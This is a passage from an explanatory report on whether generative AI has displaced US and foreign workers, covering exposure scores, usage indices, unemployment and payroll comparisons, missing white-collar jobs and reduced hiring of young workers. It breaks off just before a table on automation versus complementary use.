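# Job losses from artificial intelligence: the evidence so far and whether they could cause social instability

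## What counts as losing a job to AI, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or answering customers. The present debate about AI and jobs mostly concerns generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request. It became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Newer systems also work as agents, which carry out a long series of steps towards a given goal with little supervision. Economists and employers disagree about whether many people have already lost their jobs to this technology, how many could lose them in future, and whether large losses would threaten social order. Evidence on one of these questions often does little to answer the others, and the answers to all of them depend on what counts as a lost job.

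### Four ways to lose work

Economists call it displacement when people lose work because a machine now does it. Dismissal is the visible form, but an employer can also shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. If 15 people leave a firm of 100 in an ordinary year, and the firm hires ten replacements and gives the rest of the work to software, it ends the year with 95 staff and no layoffs. Five applicants miss out on work, and they will never know which jobs they would have had. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that human resources executives see merged roles and avoided hiring more than outright cuts.

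Workers can keep their jobs but earn less, as when a translator moves from translating to correcting machine drafts at a lower rate. Some people leave the labour force by retiring early, going back to college or giving up looking for work.

The unemployment rate captures only part of this. It is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by the labour force (those people plus everyone in work). It rises when a dismissed worker starts looking for a new job, but not when a graduate who would have become a programmer works in a bar instead, or when someone's pay falls. The rate even drops when unemployed people stop looking for work. If 50 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 5%. If ten of them stop looking, it falls to about 4% (40 out of 990), though nobody has found work. Much of the research therefore uses headcounts, wages, and hires and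 separations (people joining and leaving an employer) instead.

### Why automating a task need not remove a job

Most economists analyse automation by task, not by job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of making a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting, transport and sales. People or machines can do each task. When machines take over a task from workers (the displacement effect), production also becomes cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as app development (the reinstatement effect). Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

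In their model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do everything up to point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, labour's share of income is N − I. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so workers receive 60% of what the economy produces. Automation that raises I to 0.5 cuts their share to 50%. Total pay is output times labour's share, so output would have to grow by 20% to keep total pay the same. Alternatively, enough new tasks to raise N to 1.1 would restore their share to 60%.

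So mediocre automation, which replaces people while adding little to output, harms workers most. Benjamin Jones similarly argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that AI automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not model how much of a fall in total pay comes from lost jobs and how much from lower wages.

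In any single industry, AI's effect on jobs depends mainly on how much demand grows when prices fall. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works this out for the case where labour is the only cost and competition keeps prices equal to costs. If AI halves the labour needed per unit, the price also halves. The price elasticity of demand measures how buyers respond, and is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each unit needs half the labour, so the number of jobs is multiplied by 2^ε ÷ 2.

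| Elasticity of demand | Sales after the price halves | Labour per unit | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 50% | 71% |
| 1 | 200% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 50% | 141% |

The cotton industry has fitted both ends of this table at different times. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour as before. Bessen explained the later fall in employment in a column for VoxEU, an economics site. The average adult in the early 1800s had one set of clothes and bought more as soon as cloth got cheaper, but by the mid-twentieth century most closets were full. US mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts for some of that fall.

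Bessen's arithmetic applies only while people remain part of production. If AI does every task in making a product, higher sales won't bring the jobs back. The arithmetic also covers one industry at a time, and people who lose work there may find it elsewhere. These moves are hard to track. According to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*, official statistics do not easily capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, so losses may show up in the data before gains do.

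### Which jobs could AI affect?

Researchers began predicting where these effects would fall before there was much to observe. Their predictions usually take the form of exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. One widely used set comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted the work into three classes:

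- E0: a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone could cut the time by at least half, at equal quality.
- E2: the model could do so only with extra software built around it.

The main score for an occupation is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in those two classes, and tasks that O\*NET lists as core count double. E2 gets half weight because the extra software takes further investment. Consider an occupation with four core tasks and two supplementary ones, for a total weight of ten. If two core tasks are E1, and one core and one supplementary task are E2, then E1 is 0.4, E2 is 0.3 and β is 0.55. On this measure about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed.

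A high score does not mean that a job is about to disappear. If a worker can do a task in half the time, the employer might want twice the output or half the staff, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between the two. The economist Bharat Chandar lists mathematicians, court reporters, proofreaders and programmers among the most exposed occupations, and power-line installers and truck mechanics among the least, but warns in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026) that exposure is not displacement. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings are also rough. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations, and they agreed with GPT-4's labels on only about 66% of cases under the β measure. They were also judging the models of 2023, so some work they rated E0 may no longer belong in that category.

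### What do people actually use AI for?

Records of how people use AI avoid some of this guesswork. The AI company Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts samples of conversations with its model, Claude, by task and by how the user works. Anthropic (2026) classes a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, either in a single instruction ("translate this document") or with repeated small corrections. It classes a conversation as augmentation when the user and the AI work on something together.

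In September 2025 Anthropic found that automation made up 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets companies' own software call Claude, compared with about half of use on the Claude.ai website. In February 2026 it saw complementary use, as opposed to automation, rise slightly in both. The trade site PPC Land reports that complementary use on Claude.ai rose from 52% to 53% over three months. It also reports a sharp fall in automation in the business data, which it attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

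The split between automation and complementary use needs careful reading, partly because it depends on the product. According to Anthropic's June 2026 data, people who write a blog post in the chat window or in Cowork, its tool for office work, typically go through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while those who write one in Claude Code, its programming agent, typically give a single instruction.

More fundamentally, the index covers only people who use Claude. About 30% of that use comes from computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 4% of US jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that all chat logs have a further problem, because the software that classifies a conversation usually does not know the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET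 assigns to occupations with 2.4% of workers. Those conversations probably include lawyers polishing contracts.

Bick and colleagues instead asked nearly 14,000 US workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which they used AI for. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations, depending on the score. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same team, gives examples of inaccurate predictions. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, against a predicted 61%, perhaps because they handle confidential records. Among special education teachers, 70.9% used it, roughly double the prediction.

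AI can fully take over a task without anyone losing a job. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans, and one in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Those tasks were displaced, but the coworker may well have moved on to other work.

### How many firms and workers use AI?

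Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The low estimates come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the Bureau's figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18%, largely because the Bureau changed the question. The Bureau had asked about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). AI use has grown since then. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and reached 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

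Firm size explains a good deal of the disagreement between surveys. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. In the October figures plotted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Counting every firm equally therefore gives a lower rate than weighting firms by employment. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that weighting by employment raised last winter's rate from 18% to 32%.

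The higher figures come from different samples and looser definitions of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. The consultancy McKinsey puts the figure at nearly nine in ten, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which manages business expenses, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as more than half of all businesses, which is too strong because Ramp's clients lean towards technology firms and Ramp itself describes them as unrepresentative.

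In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Other polls give much lower figures. Epoch AI cites a Pew Research Center figure of about one in five for October 2025, when the figure in Bick's survey was around 40%. A gap that wide must come from differences in the questions and the samples. Use is also shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70% of the people who do it.

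### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

Researchers usually look for displacement by combining exposure scores with employment records. They rank occupations by exposure, divide them into fifths and set each group's employment in November 2022 to 100. Suppose that by 2026 the least exposed fifth stands at 110 and the most exposed at 104. Employment in the most exposed fifth is then about 5.5% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed (104 ÷ 110 = 0.945). This shortfall is the relative employment gap. It can occur without any dismissals, and in this example employment rose in both groups. The best-known study to use this method, by Chandar and two Stanford colleagues, examines payroll records for young workers.

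The comparison is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether the groups were already diverging before November 2022, which economists call a pre-trend. They can also look for confounders, meaning other causes that would produce the same pattern. SIEPR lists the rise in US interest rates from March 2022, the surge in hiring during the pandemic and the spread of remote work as possible confounders. Researchers usually address these by comparing occupations that are alike in, for example, their sensitivity to interest rates but differ in their exposure to AI, though this works only for causes they have thought to measure.

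Using November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, as the starting date is also a problem because employers took time to adopt it. Ten months later, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. A gap that opens within weeks of the release is therefore harder to attribute to AI than one that widens from 2024 onwards.

The gap also doesn't give the number of jobs lost. If displaced programmers retrain as mechanics, they add to the comparison group and the gap grows, though they are all in work. If AI reduced hiring equally everywhere, the gap would be zero. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a relative measure can mislead when its components are hidden. It examines an index of AI-skilled hiring relative to all hiring, whose provider does not release the two counts. The index rises if AI-skilled hiring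 grows or if total hiring shrinks, and its statistical link with employment can be positive or negative even when AI has no effect. In the paper's European data, the smallest effect that could have been detected reliably was 1.8 to 4.5 times the size of the link found, so a null result there would be very weak evidence of no effect. Payroll studies avoid the problem of hidden components if they publish headcounts for both groups, but they may still be unable to detect effects reliably if a handful of occupations drive the result.

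### Unrest and instability

The political effects of job loss also need defining. Social unrest means collective protest, riots and strikes directed at employers or the state. Social instability is broader and also includes political violence, the collapse of established parties and the breakdown of institutions. A dockworkers' strike against automated cranes is unrest, though in most democracies it is also fairly ordinary politics. A lone attack on a technology executive is political violence, so it counts as instability, but it isn't unrest because it isn't collective. The collapse of a governing party at an election is also instability, and it can happen without any protests.

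The form that job loss takes may affect how people respond politically. Workers dismissed together share an employer, a dismissal date and a grievance. People who would have applied for jobs that were never advertised share none of these, which plausibly makes a protest harder to organise, but they can still vote against the government.

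## Has AI raised unemployment or reduced total employment?

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The cut is too small to mean much. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government has just lowered its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, a correction more than nine times the size of November's cut.

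The low unemployment rate is not very informative either. Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. The rate in November 2025 was 4.6%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *64,000 jobs added in November, unemployment rate edged up to 4.6%* (2025). The US labour force numbers about 170 million, so if that million were still in it and looking for work, the rate today would also be about 4.6%. Many of them have presumably retired, and Brown notes that fewer immigrants are arriving, so the economy can keep unemployment low while creating far fewer jobs than it used to.

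Layoffs are also rare. First-time claims for unemployment insurance fell below 200,000 a week in September (Berger, 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*). Unemployment is still above its low of 3.4% in April 2023 (NYC Comptroller, *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?*), but the national totals show no sign of mass job losses.

Those totals combine the jobs AI removes with the jobs it creates. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. A January article on the World Economic Forum (2026) site cites LinkedIn's count of 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineers and data annotators, and more than 600,000 data-centre jobs. Some of the people in these new jobs would otherwise have had similar jobs under another title. To find displacement, researchers have to compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones.

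### Unemployment in exposed and unexposed occupations

Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. These figures extend a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. They use data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and exposure scores published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If AI were making many people unemployed, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

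Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, reached a similar result in March 2026 using their own new measure of AI exposure. They called the change in the unemployment gap between exposed and insulated workers small and insignificant, according to Digital Applied (2026).

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations instead, using what economists call a dissimilarity index. The standard version takes each occupation's share of employment at two dates, adds up the differences regardless of sign, and halves the total:

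D = ½ × Σ |share now − share then|

Suppose a country has three occupations, with 50%, 30% and 20% of workers in 2022 and 47%, 31% and 22% today. The differences add up to 6 points, and the index, D, is half of that, or 3%. At least 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. Yale compared how the index has changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after personal computers and the internet arrived.

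The first edition covered 33 months, and a Brookings article by its co-authors described the labour market as broadly stable. The mix of jobs was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used, according to the key findings reprinted in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment. Yale's analysis of October 14, 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

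The newsletter writer Dave Friedman objects that such tools can't detect how AI is changing work. He is right that a programmer who now supervises AI agents still counts as a programmer, but that programmer hasn't lost a job. A bigger weakness for measuring displacement is that the index ignores total employment. If every occupation shrank by 5%, D would be zero.

One recent study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, does find that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. These workers take longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster than others.

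A simple model shows why slower job finding is enough to raise unemployment. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at

u = s ÷ (s + f)

If 1% of workers leave or lose their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at 3.8%. If only 20% of unemployed people find jobs each month, the rate rises to 4.8%, even though employers dismiss no more people than before.

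Kaymak and SIEPR may disagree because they use different exposure measures and starting dates, but the reason isn't clear. The gap in SIEPR's figures is only 0.08 points, so a modest change of method might reverse it. Both findings suggest that any effect on unemployment among exposed workers as a whole has not come from a burst of dismissals.

Unemployment insurance records from California mostly fit this. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted claims by the claimant's occupation and found no statewide surge from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Claims did rise and stay high among exposed workers with college degrees, and among those in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. By September, however, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had dropped by 4% or 9%,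 depending on the exposure measure. One would expect AI to displace people first in the Bay Area, but technology firms also hired most heavily there during the pandemic, so the rise in claims there could reflect either AI or a correction after that hiring.

Young workers are a partial exception. In payroll data from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. However, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment this summer.

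### Are 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing?

If employers respond to AI mostly by hiring less, the losses should mainly be jobs that were never created. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the earlier trend had continued. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers retrain for an AI economy, with money from two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

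The estimate in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) extends the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present. On that path there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which years set the trend. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, estimates it at 3 million jobs in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He bases the trend on 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by a steady 1.9% a year. Another estimate for these industries, in Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), uses 2010 to 2019.

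| Years that set the trend | Missing jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | 1.5 million | Irwin and Brown |
| 2010–2019 | 2.3 million | Axios |
| 2015–2019 | 3 million | Levanon |

The estimates date from different months and may not cover exactly the same industries, but the pattern makes sense because the longest period includes the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers the average growth rate. Small changes in the assumed rate matter because they compound. If Levanon had assumed growth of 1.4% a year instead of 1.9%, his estimate of 3 million missing jobs would fall by about 1.1 million.

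The choice of baseline also affects the case for the main rival explanation, that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting since. Levanon rejects this partly because employment had only just returned to his trend line by late 2022. Against a slower trend line, the same employment would have been above the line, which is consistent with over-hiring. His other arguments are stronger. Information, the sector closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, while banking, insurance, consulting and administrative support account for most of the rest. A correction should also end eventually, but the gap was still widening in early 2026.

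Higher interest rates may also have contributed, as the Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers caution. Slower growth of the labour force could be another cause, since there may no longer be enough workers for employment to follow its 2010s trend. It can't be the only cause, though, because other industries have kept adding jobs. The industry totals are also a rough guide to office work, because professional and business services, which make up about two-thirds of Levanon's gap, include temporary staff, cleaners and security guards.

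AI is a poor explanation for how the shortfall began, because white-collar employment peaked between November 2022 and April 2023, when few firms used AI for anything. Axios suggests that firms first cut surplus staff in 2023, then streamlined and automated their work in 2023 and 2024 to cope with fewer people, and from 2025 began to use AI, or to expect it, to save more. Levanon's *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core* supports this account, showing that output in these industries kept growing after 2022 while employment flattened or fell. But output per worker rises both when AI does some of the work and when a firm sheds people it didn't need. So AI may well explain part of the shortfall since 2025, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

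Even the full 1.5 million would be only about 1% of the 159 million US jobs, so office work can shrink without much effect on the national figures. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) compares this with manufacturing, which lost 3 million jobs, or 18% of its workforce, between 2000 and 2006. National unemployment averaged 4.6% in 2006, but many former factory workers had retired early, taken lower-paid work or stopped working.

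### Programmers, clerks and freelancers

Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before, according to a March 2026 paper by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto, summarised by SIEPR. Programmers should be among the first to lose work, since they use AI more than almost anyone. Employers did advertise fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. Postings for white-collar roles fell by 35.8% between early 2023 and early 2025, and postings for software developers and business analysts fell roughly twice as fast, according to Revelio Labs figures in Quartz (2026).

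Developer postings on the job site Indeed have since started to recover, growing faster than postings for other occupations over the year to July 2026, while AI agents became much better at programming. This counts against the view that AI caused the earlier collapse, but postings are recovering from a very low base. If they fell by 70%, from 100 to 30, a 30% rise would take them only to 39.

Clerical work looks worse. Fast Company Middle East reports that Levanon analysed two years of government data and found that the number of customer service staff, bookkeepers and records clerks was falling rapidly, while the number of managers, engineers, scientists and lawyers was still growing. He also checked that the clerical decline wasn't simply due to clerks working in shrinking industries. Many AI exposure scores rank lawyers above clerks, so the growth in lawyers is surprising if one expects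 job losses to follow those scores.

Bessen's argument about prices and demand suggests why AI could reduce employment in call centres. SIEPR reports that staff at one call centre resolved 15% more problems with an AI assistant, so each problem took about 13% less labour. Lowering the company's cost per call doesn't make customers call more often, so the company can manage with fewer staff. Cheaper legal advice or software, by contrast, might attract new buyers. However, in the payroll records that SIEPR cites, employment of older customer service representatives has held steady or grown.

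Translators and freelance writers are harder to track because many of them are self-employed, and the payroll survey leaves out self-employed people. The household survey counts anyone who did even an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. A translator who loses two-thirds of her commissions therefore still counts as employed, and her loss would appear only in figures for hours or earnings.

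### Has AI held down pay?

The boldest estimate of AI's effect on pay comes from Apollo Global Management, an asset manager. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude to score 321 occupations, and classed those scoring at least 0.5 as highly exposed. They compared real wage changes in the two groups after 2023, allowing for permanent differences between occupations and for anything that affected all occupations in the same year. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment, and conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by paying workers less instead of employing fewer.

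Edlich and Slok's estimate seems to mean that pay in exposed occupations is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, which is a larger loss than their wording suggests. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. A slowdown in annual pay growth from, say, 2% to 1.87% would cost a worker on that salary less than $100 in a year.

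There is reason to doubt that AI caused the estimated losses of 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. There was no significant effect on top earners. A 24% loss within a few years would be extraordinary, and service workers are not the people who use AI most. Low-paid workers also got unusually large pay rises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022. If those gains later faded, the decline could appear in the estimates as an effect of AI.

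The evidence from new graduates is more direct. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the most exposed college majors earned 13% less at first, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Rainey reports that hourly pay for workers in general rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7%. Such weak pay growth is unusual with unemployment at 4%. Perhaps the threat of automation makes workers less willing to push for a rise, but the national average can't be used to separate that effect from ordinary inflation outpacing pay.

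### Evidence from other countries

Denmark has some of the best data because researchers there could link workers' use of AI to their employers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 7,000 firms in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Applied. They found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings, according to SIEPR. SIEPR also cites British research that finds weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, much as in the United States.

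In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared 133 countries from 2010 to 2024. They scored each country by the average AI exposure of its occupations, weighted by employment, and tested whether unemployment rose more in more exposed countries after 2022. The estimate was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a country one standard deviation more exposed than another, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate to a rise of about 0.9. A rise of 0.9 points would be serious, so the result is very weak evidence that AI has had no effect on unemployment. Unemployment was also already following a different trend in the more exposed countries before 2018.

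National comparisons are particularly poor at detecting job losses in places such as India and the Philippines, where foreign companies send call-centre, bookkeeping and programming work. AI could plausibly eliminate many of these jobs, since the clients can switch to software without dismissing anyone at home. Paul and colleagues weight occupations by each country's employment in 2010, so their comparison misses the growth of outsourcing since then. The industries also employ a small part of the national workforce, so a loss that could be disastrous for a city built around call centres would have a much smaller effect on national unemployment. If outsourcing provided 3% of a country's jobs and lost a fifth of them, national unemployment would rise by at most about 0.6 points, even if none of those workers found other work.

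### How large an effect could the data miss?

The unemployment comparisons rule out mass displacement, at least where displaced workers are still looking for work. Roughly 32 million people work in the fifth of US occupations most exposed to AI. If AI had put 5% of them out of work and they had stayed unemployed, 1.6 million more people would be looking for jobs, and the group's unemployment rate would have risen by about 5 percentage points. It has risen by 0.77 points. Even if AI caused that entire rise, it would account for about 250,000 unemployed people.

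Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed. If a survey reaches 10,000 people in each fifth of occupations and 3% of them are unemployed, the margin of error on each unemployment rate is about 0.33 percentage points either way. Comparing how the rates of two groups changed between two dates requires four such rates, which doubles the margin to about 0.67 points. Averaging over several months narrows it somewhat. A half-point rise in unemployment in the most exposed fifth, or about 160,000 people, might therefore be impossible to tell from chance, and it would raise the national rate by only 0.1 points.

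Job losses that unemployment rates don't capture could be even larger. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never worked don't count towards any occupation's rate. These rates also exclude people who lost their jobs and then retired or found other work. If AI were responsible for a third of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, or 500,000, the unemployment rate might not change.

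Much of this evidence is also old, given how quickly AI is changing. The Danish and cross-country data end in 2024 and Apollo's end in 2025, when AI agents could do far less than they can now and fewer firms used them.

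## Are young workers being hired less in jobs that AI can do?

US employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, which is the strongest sign so far that AI may be displacing workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll records behind this finding, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this decline, first appeared in August 2025, and its August 2026 revision follows employment up to June 2026.

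### The payroll records

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and counted their full-time employees under 70, which left 3.5 to 5 million people a month. ADP matches job titles to standard occupations. The team ranked these occupations by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into fifths.

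The main advantage of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) is its sample size. An earlier version had records of at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in every month, while the household survey behind the official unemployment rate reached at most 51,000 employed people of all ages. But the paper has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants, for its sample to mirror the economy. The sample also leans heavily towards work exposed to AI, with 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and only 6% in the least exposed fifth, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

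Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no widespread displacement of workers, which fits the unemployment figures.

### How a fall of 11% becomes a gap of 19%

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups start at 100 in November 2022, they end at 89 and 110:

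89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. About half of this gap is a decline in employment, and the other half is growth that did not happen. Older workers show no comparable gap. In the same occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

The 19% shortfall probably overstates the harm, because young people who took less exposed jobs instead raise employment in the comparison group. Exposed occupations accounted for 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022. Their decline reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations added about 4, so the total fell by 1.9%. If AI only moved young people between occupations, without changing how many worked, and both sets of occupations would otherwise have changed at the same rate, each would without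 AI have ended at about 98% of its 2022 employment. Exposed occupations ended at 89%, so their shortfall would be 9% (89 ÷ 98 = 0.91).

Earlier versions of the study gave smaller headline figures of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. Those came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a firm halved all its hiring because sales were poor, both sets of jobs would be hit equally, so the slump would not affect the comparison. The 2026 revision uses the plain ratio, which needs no modelling choices. On that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points since then, rather than the six points suggested by comparing the headline figures.

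The change of method has a drawback, because the plain ratio doesn't remove the effects of firm-wide problems. The within-firm estimates have also become less stable since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they assign occupations. These estimates still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes.

The decline extends well beyond programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by September 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak, and that the number of young customer service staff had also fallen while the number of older staff had risen. Among health aides, whose work AI can do little of, the youngest group grew fastest. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but by only 9% in the Midwest and 7%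 in the South. Like the Bay Area's unemployment claims, the larger fall in the West could reflect either AI or the correction in technology hiring.

### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hires and separations have both become rarer since 2022, at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, which is evidence against the idea that employers were dismissing young staff because of AI. But a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022 between young workers in exposed jobs and those in unexposed ones.

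Employment of 22–25-year-olds is unusually sensitive to a slowdown in hiring because nobody stays in that age group for more than four years. Suppose a firm employs 100 people in this group, and each year 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 leave. The firm has to hire 40 people of that age a year to stay at 100. If it hires 36 instead, it will have 96 after one year and about 92 after three, without dismissing anyone.

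According to *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve analysis, the decline comes mainly from fewer people moving straight into these jobs from outside the labour force. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed account for less of it. People outside the labour force don't count as unemployed, which helps to explain why the loss barely shows in unemployment figures.

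### Does the decline follow automation?

If AI is responsible, job losses among young workers should be larger in occupations where people use it to replace work (automation) than where they use it for help (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index. For each occupation, they measured total Claude use, the share that was automation and the share that was complementary, then estimated how employment growth varied with each measure while holding the other two constant. The table shows the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure (a typical difference between occupations).

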